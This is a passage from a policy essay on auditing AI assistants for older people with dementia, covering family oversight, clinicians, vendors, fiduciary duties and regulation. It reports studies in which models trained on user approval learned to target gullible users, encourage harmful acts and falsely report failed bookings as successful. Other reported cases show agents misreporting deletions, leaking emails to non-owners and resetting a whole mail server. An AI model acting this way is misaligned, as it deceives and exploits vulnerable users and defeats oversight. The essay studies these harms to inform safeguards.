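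Carers may also have trouble checking what the assistant does. For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten older Americans who reported cognitive decline, each with one of their helpers. Five of the ten helpers reported cognitive decline too. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025), five of the nine family carers said they had memory problems. Both teams recruited mainly through senior centres in poorer areas, and many of the carers were spouses or friends of about the same age, so the proportion would be lower among adult children. Still, when an 80-year-old's carer is also 80, neither may be able to audit the assistant.

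### What vendors let a relative see

Vendors have built most of their family tools for parents of teenagers. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025 let a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and turn off voice, image generation and memory of past chats, but could not read the conversations. If OpenAI's systems and human reviewers detected signs of a serious risk, such as self-harm, the company would notify the parent. The teenager could unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI would notify the parent of that too.

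These triggers would miss most of what an adult with dementia needs someone to notice. A second kettle is not an emergency, and an invitation to New York looks like an emergency only to someone who knows that the hostess does not exist. The controls also worked only while the child used the linked account. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. A user with dementia might do the same by accident.

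Few families turn such tools on, if social media is any guide. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 400,000 of them, or 2 per cent, had linked their accounts to its parental tool. The figure is old and comes from a messaging app, but uptake may be even lower among people with 80-year-old parents, because hardly anyone has told them to supervise a chatbot, whereas parents of teenagers have been warned about social media for years.

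American stockbrokers use an arrangement that suits adults better. Since 2018 the industry's own regulator, FINRA, has required firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer. The firm may speak to this person if it suspects financial exploitation or is worried about the customer's health. The contact cannot trade in the account, and being named does not give them access to view it. An assistant could use the same arrangement, with the user choosing the contact while still able to. But the firm decides when to call, so the contact learns only what the firm has noticed and is willing to report.

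Some research prototypes show carers much more. *AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that manages calendars and to-do lists for people with Alzheimer's disease. It records every change it makes in an audit trail, and the carer can review the trail and alter completed actions. Facts about medicines and allergies are kept in a separate store, which the carer verifies and the assistant can read but not change. In a pilot, four women with mild-to-moderate dementia used the assistant to add a calendar entry, make a to-do item and check their allergy list. They found it trustworthy and likeable. No carers took part, so the pilot provides no evidence that carers would open the audit trail or spot a mistake in it.

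A relative could receive full transcripts, summaries or only alerts. Full transcripts are the best evidence, but they take the longest to read and intrude most on the user's privacy. They may also become less useful as evidence once the user knows about them and starts to hold back.

A summary solves the problem of the auditor's limited time, but it can leave out what the auditor needs to know. From "Arranged to visit a friend in New York on Tuesday," Linda would have learned enough to start asking questions. "Had a friendly chat" would have been just as true, but she could not have known from it what was missing. If the assistant or its vendor writes the summary, the party being audited chooses what evidence the auditor sees.

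Alerts protect privacy best, but they cover only the harms somebody foresaw. An alert system built on Meta's own standards would not have flagged the invitation to New York. Carers in Chang and colleagues' study worried that they would get messages so constantly that they would miss something important. One wife thought that alerts about her husband's driving would stress her, but she also did not want him to hurt anybody.

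A short weekly summary might be a tolerable compromise if every item links to the passage it summarizes. The relative would read the passages about money or strangers, plus one or two chosen at random, which can reveal what the summary left out. Nobody appears to have tested this with families.

### Whom the assistant works for

All these tools are built on the assumption that the relative should be told. Chang and colleagues asked 16 healthy older adults, and nine people with memory problems together with their carers, to react to storyboards about a household "bot". In one, Felix, who has wandered off several times before, tries to leave the house while his wife is at the shops, and the bot locks the door and messages her. In another, a woman tells her son that she stopped at a green light only once, and the bot tells him about two more incidents from the same week.

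Even people with memory problems disagreed about whether the bot should tell their families about their mistakes. One woman feared that her children could ask it about her driving and that it would "rat you out". A 69-year-old man who saw a storyboard about overspending thought his children would need to know if he often made such mistakes. Carers wanted to control the bot because they felt responsible for what happened, but they also wanted it to hide the person's decline from everyone else.

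Several people with memory problems hoped the bot would become their advocate once they could no longer speak for themselves. One suggested writing it into her legal paperwork. A healthy participant had a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was afraid to find another lawyer in case her son stopped loving her. The participant thought a bot could raise the matter safely, because nobody could accuse it of wanting the money.

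This is the most appealing argument for an assistant that is loyal only to its user, but it mistakenly overlooks the vendor. The assistant does not stand to inherit the user's money, but its vendor may well want to sell the user things. The participants were also reacting to drawings of an imaginary product, so their answers are better evidence of what they fear from their families than of how they would treat a real assistant.

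Lee and colleagues studied what people conceal. One participant, an 86-year-old woman who used a power wheelchair, needed help getting dressed every morning. Her next-door neighbour came in to help, with other friends as reserves, and she left her front door unlocked for them. She worked to keep her son from finding out. He had a full-time job and three college-age children, and she wanted to stay independent of him. Many other participants hid needs from their adult children that they freely disclosed to neighbours. This may help explain why relatives predict so poorly, since they can't take into account what they haven't been told. It also suggests that a neighbour will sometimes be a better auditor than an adult child.

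Lee and colleagues argue from cases like this that designers should stop assuming full transparency is good for older people. They suggest that an assistant might give a nearby friend only the details of the current task, and later send distant family a brief summary for peace of mind. But their own evidence also shows that secrecy can be harmful. Participants skipped meals, cancelled medical appointments and lived among piles of belongings that could trip them, and their helpers did not talk about it. The unlocked door was itself a risk. However, none of the ten participants had a dementia diagnosis, and all could consent to the study. The 86-year-old woman had weighed her security against her independence, and there is no sign that she misunderstood the tradeoff.

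Much of the conflict between privacy and oversight eases if information about the user's life is separated from information about the assistant's conduct. A niece who audits her aunt's assistant needs to know that it spent £60 at a shop her aunt had never used, but not that her aunt asked about incontinence pads. The receipt may show what the £60 was for, but a tool could often display the amount and the payee and hide the item. The assistant should never use a promise to keep the user's secrets as a reason to hide its own mistakes.

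By default, an assistant can reasonably keep a secret about the user's life as long as the user understands the possible consequences. It should tell someone when serious harm is likely and the user cannot grasp the danger, even after an explanation. It should tell the person the user named, who may not be the nearest relative, and tell the user that it is doing so. Before disclosure is warranted, if a user is hiding from her son that she needs help dressing and he asks about her mornings, the assistant can say that she prefers to discuss that herself. It should not say that she dresses without help, because a family that has caught the assistant lying for its user cannot rely on anything else it reports. Cases in which the user's understanding comes and goes are harder, and no study of care networks has yet tested a rule for them.

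### Who checks the family

An assistant's loyalty to its user matters most when the relative overseeing it is a threat to the user. Ron Acierno and colleagues surveyed 5,777 Americans aged 60 or over for the National Elder Mistreatment Study (2010), and 5.2 per cent reported current financial abuse by a family member. In a survey of older adults in New York State that Janey Peterson and colleagues published in 2014, relatives were responsible for more than half of the financial exploitation cases. Both surveys relied on people well enough to answer questions, so they are weak evidence about users with dementia, who would find the abuse harder to notice or report.

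Making a relative the auditor can give that relative more power over the user. A carer who controls the assistant's settings could approve payments to himself, block messages from a sister, or see from the calendar when his mother is meeting her solicitor. A relative can also influence the user without doing anything criminal. In a report by Alzheimer Europe's working groups of people with dementia and carers, one woman says she feels able to make her own decisions but finds it difficult when her worried husband tells her what he thinks she should do. The report asks for protection that respects autonomy and consent, with the caveat "don't wrap me in cotton wool either".

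An assistant could help check the relative. In one of Chang and colleagues' storyboards, the bot tells a woman that she has been giving her niece an unusually large amount of money. If the woman cannot follow the warning or remember it, it has to go to someone else, and it is useless if the only other person on the account is the niece.

Courts and government agencies have long dealt with a similar problem. In England and Wales, the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy to make decisions for a person who lacks capacity. The Public Guardian supervises the deputy, who normally has to submit an annual report. A deputy who handles money usually also has to take out a security bond against losses. A relative who holds a lasting power of attorney is not routinely supervised. The Public Guardian can investigate an attorney, but generally does so after someone raises a concern. There is a good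 reason for the difference, since the person chose the attorney while they had capacity. But the niece with a power of attorney would work largely unobserved unless another relative or a bank complained.

The US Social Security Administration pays some people's benefits to a representative payee, who must spend the money on the beneficiary's needs. Most payees complete an annual report. Congress removed that duty in 2018 for spouses, and for parents who live with the beneficiary, although they must still keep records. The law requires periodic site visits to individuals who act for 15 or more beneficiaries, which leaves out nearly every relative. In 2007, a National Research Council committee recommended redesigning the annual form so that it would produce meaningful accounts.

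American courts have failed more dramatically at supervising guardians. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2010 on 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In 12 of the 20, the courts had failed to oversee guardians after appointing them. The office's investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states, using two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. They met the requirements in all four. The office picked the 20 cases because they had gone wrong, and it could not say how common such abuse was.

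Both systems rely on reports written by the people they supervise, and they check least often on relatives who manage only one person's affairs. With so many families, infrequent checks are hard to avoid. Self-reporting is easier to improve on for an assistant, because the vendor or the bank could send the same summary of payments to two people in different households. Sending it to two siblings who distrust each other may protect their mother better than an annual form, though the arrangement could make her miserable.

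### What clinicians could judge

A doctor or nurse is usually independent of both the family and the vendor, and most people with dementia already see one. In 2019, 87 per cent of the nearly 2 million people with dementia in traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, received care from a physician, according to the Alzheimer's Association. Primary care clinicians are well placed to notice missed appointments, weight loss or erratic use of medicines. They could compare what the assistant has said about medication with the prescription, and ask whether a user who has become withdrawn is spending all day talking to it.

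Clinicians would be of little help with the rest of the assistant's work. Their medical training does not equip them to judge whether a third umbrella was overpriced, or whether an assistant steered its user towards a particular pharmacy. They see the user for a few minutes at a time and have no record of purchases. Relatives may be better judges of the user's wishes despite their errors, since Meier and colleagues cite evidence that surrogates predict patients' preferences more accurately than physicians do. Clinicians also have authority only over the prescription, and cannot cancel an order or switch the assistant off.

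Clinicians have even less time for checking than families do. The Alzheimer's Association uses an estimate that one geriatrician can care for about 700 older adults with complex needs. If a fifth of them used assistants and the geriatrician spent five minutes a month checking each person's assistant, the work would take nearly 12 hours a month. The United States had 7,454 certified geriatricians in 2021 and needed about 24,000. The checking would therefore fall mostly to primary care, where 39 per cent of the clinicians the Association surveyed were never or only sometimes comfortable diagnosing dementia.

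A clinician who does look may still miss a medical error. In an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and were right 73 per cent of the time without help. When they saw the predictions of a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them what the model had relied on could have exposed the fault, but it made no significant difference. Also in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with an AI system's suggested score. Very experienced radiologists scored 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

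Training people to use AI does not seem to fix this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues worked with 44 physicians who had all completed an AI literacy course. Half of them received advice from a language model that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they scored 14 points lower on diagnosis than colleagues who received sound advice. Auditors have one advantage over these physicians, which is that they are looking for mistakes and do not need the advice to finish a diagnosis. But these were also short exercises in which clinicians had the case in front of them and were supposed to be thinking about it, while a doctor who skims an assistant's messages between appointments has less information.

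Alerts sent to the clinic would compete with the many that doctors already override. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues' 2006 review of studies found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts in prescribing software. Many of those alerts deserved to be overridden, but doctors could dismiss a warning about an assistant along with them.

Clinicians also have reason to refuse transcripts, since a clinic that receives one may have to answer for anything it misses. *CAREMIRROR* (Shi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which discusses a system that would show clinicians how family carers are coping, makes the related point that measuring depression brings responsibilities beyond collecting and displaying the scores. The 14 carers interviewed welcomed a clinician's attention if it led to real follow-up, but thought automatic sharing could make them less candid. They were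 talking about their own wellbeing, not a patient's chats, but a user who confides in an assistant might feel the same about a doctor reading the conversation.

Payment is another obstacle, though perhaps an easier one to remove. Since July 2024, Medicare has been testing a scheme called GUIDE, in which more than 300 organisations offer coordinated dementia care, training for carers, respite and a round-the-clock support line. The Alzheimer's Association's list of GUIDE services does not include auditing an assistant, but a care coordinator who already knows the household could ask about the assistant at a routine review. The request would have to be small, because a clinician would probably not read a month of transcripts. A daughter could bring one page of what the assistant has told her mother about her tablets, which the clinician could check in a ten-minute appointment.

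## Vendors and regulators as auditors

Unlike families and clinics, a vendor already stores the conversations, can search them by machine, and can change the assistant for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A user's family or doctor could not have made these changes, even for that one user.

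A vendor therefore has access and authority, and software lets it review conversations that relatives don't have time to read. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using a tool that sorts and summarises them without showing researchers the raw text. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and outsiders could not have done the study without the company's help.

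The vendor is only partly competent as an auditor. Its engineers know how the model works, but not whether the woman with two kettles wanted the second one. They may not even know that she has dementia, though her assistant might have inferred it. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that an agent with access to a person's accounts can infer cognitive decline that the person never disclosed. A vendor could use that inference to protect her or to sell her things.

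Vendors do worst on independence. Every fault a vendor finds costs money to fix and may help someone sue. Some vendors do publish embarrassing findings, including OpenAI's account of the flattery, but they decide what to look for. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the results of its other tests looked good. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it.

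### Training on users' approval

OpenAI thinks one cause of the flattery was that it had begun to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. Vendors improve language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A reply can please users and still harm them, but vendors are tempted to use users' ratings as the score because the ratings are free and satisfied customers come back.

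Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training a model on user feedback could lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model predicted whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training made replies like the popular ones more likely and replies like the unpopular ones less likely. The researchers then repeated the process with the updated model. They used 128,000 opening situations across four tasks.

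When simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, the model learned to encourage them. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever they seemed to believe, however extreme.

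The booking task is the closest to a personal assistant's work. A user asked for a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A healthy traveller would eventually find out and might stop trusting the assistant, but a user who had forgotten the request could keep rating such lies favourably.

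Most people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a more realistic mix of users. Background notes described a few users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved of encouragement. The notes described the rest as independent, and they preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite treatment to two users who differed only in these traits. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the gullible group was even smaller.

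A vendor can end up with a model that encourages only gullible users without anyone there intending it. Gullible users rate a model higher when it encourages them and independent users rate it lower, so the model that scores highest is one that can tell the two groups apart.

### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a vendor that used it might be falsely reassured.

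They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political tasks, the veto removed most harmful examples, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned instead to talk users out of booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" An auditor would find this harder to spot than a lie, because a good assistant might ask the same thing.

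Having the model write out its reasoning did not help much either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments used no real people. The model saw explicit descriptions of users' character traits, which made vulnerable users easier to identify than in real life, though the researchers report that the result did not depend on calling them gullible. The models were also small by today's standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce targeting of vulnerable users, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in commercial products.

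### What later studies found

Using larger models does not reliably solve the problem. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three of the same tasks, where half of the users were easy to exploit. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy task but more in the advice and political tasks.

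The difference seems to depend on how explicit the cues are. When the researchers made the chatbot in the advice task a therapist, larger models no longer did more harm. They appeared to take more care when given an explicit sign that a user was vulnerable, but they were also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs, such as a message that sought approval. This is worrying for users with dementia, who may never mention a diagnosis but may ask the same question three times in an hour.

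Eshuijs and colleagues used a gentler training method than Williams and colleagues. They compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from things it already tended to say. Williams and colleagues picked the ten most popular and ten least popular of 160 conversations, which gives a rare but successful manipulation more chance to spread. In both studies the models learned from their own replies. Eshuijs and colleagues found that earlier safety training gives some protection in that case, but that training on replies from another source bypasses this protection. A regulator would therefore need to know how a vendor trains its model as well as what the finished model does.

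Real users also seem to reward some behaviour that should worry vendors. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as ones in which Claude confirmed a delusion of persecution. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but moderate and severe cases got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This suggests that the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study were not absurd, though it does not show that anyone trained Claude to produce such conversations, and the users who submit ratings may be unusual.

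### Why average scores hide the harm

After the training with 2 per cent gullible users, Williams and colleagues' model scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. This follows from how averages work. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 1 per cent of its conversations with every user. New training then cuts the rate to zero for 98 per cent of users and raises it to 50 per cent for the other 2 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent (0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 50), so the vendor could truthfully report that the overall rate had not changed.

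A test on 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13 per cent chance of including no vulnerable user. Testing more users would fix this only if the test conversations contained the cues the model uses to recognise vulnerable people, and standard tests mostly do not contain them. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most of the seven safety tests they examined did not predict which models would become exploitative, and that the models' behaviour before training gave almost no indication either.

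Vendors should report results separately for the users most at risk, and regulators should require this. To test how an assistant treats users with dementia, a tester could send the same request twice, once as a user who remembers yesterday's conversation and once as a user who plainly does not. Williams and colleagues point out that the most revealing check uses the same kinds of conversation the model was trained on, and that only the company that trained it can run that check. An outside auditor would need the power to order the company to run it.

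Tests on real people have a similar weakness, because their averages reveal little about people with dementia unless the tests include them and report their results separately. Vendors can afford such tests, but families cannot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends results from the safety documents for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. One finding was that how often a model tries to manipulate people is a poor guide to how well it succeeds.

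### What an outsider can detect

Someone without access to the model can still read its replies. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much the replies reveal about a deliberate kind of harm, in which a business gives its website chatbot a sales goal in hidden instructions. They asked 15 models to advise customers in 540 everyday situations, noted which of two options each model preferred, and then told the model to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

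Jiang and colleagues separated targeting from ordinary selling by pairing each vulnerable customer with a twin who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. If a hidden goal raised the share of exploitative replies from 2 to 20 per cent for customers short of money and from 2 to 10 per cent for their twins, the increases would be 18 and 8 points, and the targeting effect would be the difference, 10 points. The measured effect for the nine open-source models was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for distress.

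Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the goal in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it fairly often, but was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than otherwise identical customers who were not. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1-mini behaved much like the open-source models, but these two newer models did better, so vendors can evidently prevent this behaviour if they try.

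Jiang and colleagues did not test cognitive impairment; the closest situations they tested were a customer who did not understand the subject and one who had nobody to ask. Models exploited customers who did not understand the subject slightly less than customers who did, and having nobody to ask made no difference. These results are mildly reassuring, but each test was a single exchange, and a user with dementia may talk to the same assistant every day.

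The researchers trained detectors to distinguish exploitative sales talk from other sales talk. The detectors were 79 per cent accurate when given only the assistant's reply, and 83 per cent when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models asked to judge the same thing managed at most 62 per cent. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training, so one trained on replies that exploit money worries could easily miss an assistant exploiting forgetfulness.

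An outsider also has trouble proving who is responsible. If a business hid its commercial goal by telling the model not to reveal it, detectors trained on openly pursued goals could hardly tell whether a push came from the business or from the model's own habits. Two human judges got 56 and 66 per cent of such cases right, when guessing would get 50. Training the detectors on hidden goals helped a lot, but a company could always find a new way to hide them. Jiang and colleagues suggest requiring businesses to register their commercial goals, which would let an auditor look them up.

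### Fiduciary duties

Some legal scholars would go further and make vendors fiduciaries, who must by law put users' interests first, as lawyers must with clients. American agency law, which governs people who act for others, includes duties of loyalty (act only in the other person's interest), disclosure (tell them what they would want to know), care (be as competent as others who do such work) and obedience (follow lawful instructions and stay within the authority given). The idea is attractive for users with dementia because a duty of loyalty applies even when the user cannot watch for disloyalty.

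Assistants certainly have opportunities to be disloyal. In May 2026, Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio to recommend and buy products. Genasci Smith and colleagues say that Amazon does not tell customers how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether advertisers influence its recommendations. They would impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in fields such as health care and finance where fiduciary duties already exist. The companies would have to do at least four things:

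- disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions
- refrain from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user's interests
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions

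The brief does not consider users who lack capacity, and some of these proposals would help them more than others. Disclosure helps little if the user cannot understand it, unless a proxy also receives it. A request for consent has the same problem as any approval prompt. The ban on steering is much better because it works even if the user notices nothing. The limit on data, which covers training, also works without the user noticing. If a vendor needed informed consent before it trained on someone's ratings, it could not use ratings from people unable to consent, so training would reward the model less for pleasing them. But the vendor would first have to identify these people, which many users would resent.

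Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, object that current agents cannot perform any of the four duties. They cite a study in which 23 models gave shopping advice, and most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when their instructions prompted them to. Agents can also obey people other than their owners. One disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal details after a non-owner made the request sound urgent.

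They find the other duties no more secure. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted some names, but it had only removed them from one file and still had them in its current session. Another reset a whole mail server to delete one email. Even good agents may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and there are no established professional standards for AI agents that a court could apply. Agents also miss instructions they should follow and carry out some they should refuse.

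Cheong and colleagues add that the threat of a lawsuit does not deter software, which has no money or reputation to lose. That is true, but Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem by placing the duty on companies, which have both. An assistant's unreliability is not a good argument against the duty either, because a company that knows its assistant cannot keep a secret can choose not to sell it as a confidant.

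The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. One company may train a model, another run it, a third build the assistant, and a fourth supply the shopping tool. When the assistant buys the wrong thing, each can blame the others, and the user cannot see what any of them did. Cheong and colleagues suggest that courts could make companies liable for certain harms without proof of fault, or require whoever holds the evidence to show that they were not responsible. Either rule would especially help a user who cannot remember what happened.

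Neither proposal settles when an assistant should obey its user. A man with dementia might tell his assistant to send £4,000 to a friend he has met only online. Loyalty doesn't determine whether the assistant should send the money or hesitate out of caution, because that depends on whether he can make the decision for himself. If he can't, the vendor would need to know who may decide for him, which a general duty doesn't specify.

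Private lawsuits alone would not enforce these duties well. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that users often cannot see disloyalty and that each loss tends to be small, so they want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. These incidents would include unauthorised actions, financial damage and major departures from instructions. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have the FTC keep a register of trusted providers and would forbid agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment.

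### What regulators can demand now

The European Union's AI Act contains the rule that fits best. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Authorities need not prove that the company intended harm. Since August 2025, companies that break the ban have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

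A model that had learned to pick out and mislead confused users would probably break this rule. Billie is a less certain case. It may have talked the same way to everybody, and a company could argue that treating everyone alike does not exploit anyone's disability. An unwanted kettle is not significant harm, though small losses may add up to it. The greatest difficulty is finding evidence, because average test scores miss the kind of targeting that the Act forbids.

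American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has similar rules on disclosure and suicide, with extra protection for children. It also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

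These laws would do little for an adult with dementia. Wongbandue's conversation opened with such a notice, and the conversation may have been too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. California requires additional reminders and protection from sexual content for children, but not for adults with impaired judgment. Its law also excludes customer service bots and some voice assistants on smart speakers, which an 80-year-old may use to shop.

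Other state laws are changing. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one before the original had taken effect. According to Cheong and colleagues, New York legislators have advanced a bill that would stop chatbots from giving legal or medical advice and let users sue. The draft federal bill would not override state rules on companion bots, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

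The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stronger powers over a smaller area. It regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and it can require evidence before the product goes on sale. This would usually cover an app sold as a treatment for dementia but not a general assistant that answers questions about pills, even if its user relies on it more than on a doctor. A vendor can therefore largely avoid FDA regulation by being careful about what it claims. In November 2025 the FDA's digital health advisers met to discuss mental health devices built on generative AI, none of which the agency had authorised at the time.

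The FTC's authority covers nearly everything an assistant might do for a consumer. The agency can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test suits users with dementia well, because they can reasonably avoid so little harm. So far, though, the agency's AI cases have mostly concerned false advertising. In 2024, for example, it acted against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do.

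That may be changing. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to the Axios article *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena can obtain evidence that the outsider in Jiang and colleagues' work never sees, such as hidden instructions and training records, but investigators have to know what to ask for.

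Regulators are thus more independent of the vendor than any other auditor, except perhaps a suspicious daughter, and they have real authority once they act. But they get access only when they demand it and seldom have enough time. They also tend to act after the harm, and none of these agencies would have answered a call on the afternoon Linda was hiding her husband's phone.

### Government inspectors or private auditors

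A regulator that cannot check every vendor itself could license private auditors to do it. Congress has been considering both approaches for the most advanced models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, supports the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases and calls for a "competitive market of independent verifiers". Freedman argues that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing auditors could keep up with it.

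Auditors may favor the companies that pay them. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. This would stop companies from paying more for a favorable result, but if they also choose their evaluators, an evaluator would still have an incentive to please a client that could hire someone else next year.

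An experiment in India suggests how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories in the state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants themselves polluted less. An auditor of AI assistants probably has more room to be lenient than an auditor of factories, because it is harder to measure whether an assistant is loyal to its user than how much a factory pollutes.

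Government inspectors avoid the problem of fees but have other problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five leading AI companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But it would work only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. An agency independent of companies may still be subject to political influence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

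Five companies may be few enough to inspect, but other businesses build many products on their models. Jiang and colleagues cite research that found third-party chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 websites. It seems sensible for government staff to examine the few models that most assistants depend on, and for private auditors to check the products built on them. The regulator should assign those auditors and pay them from a levy on vendors, as in Gujarat, so that vendors bear the cost but don't choose their auditors.

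Either kind of auditor also needs instructions to look for the right harms. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The more basic problem for users with dementia is that a model could mislead thousands of them, one at a time, without coming near those thresholds.

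### Evaluators inside the company

Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

An evaluator based at a company could do things before release that an occasional visitor could not: find out whether the company had started to train on users' ratings, ask for results on users who seem confused, and have staff run the test on training conversations, which Williams and colleagues say only the trainer can run. If OpenAI's expert testers had been able to tell such an evaluator that something felt off, the company might have found it harder to overrule them.

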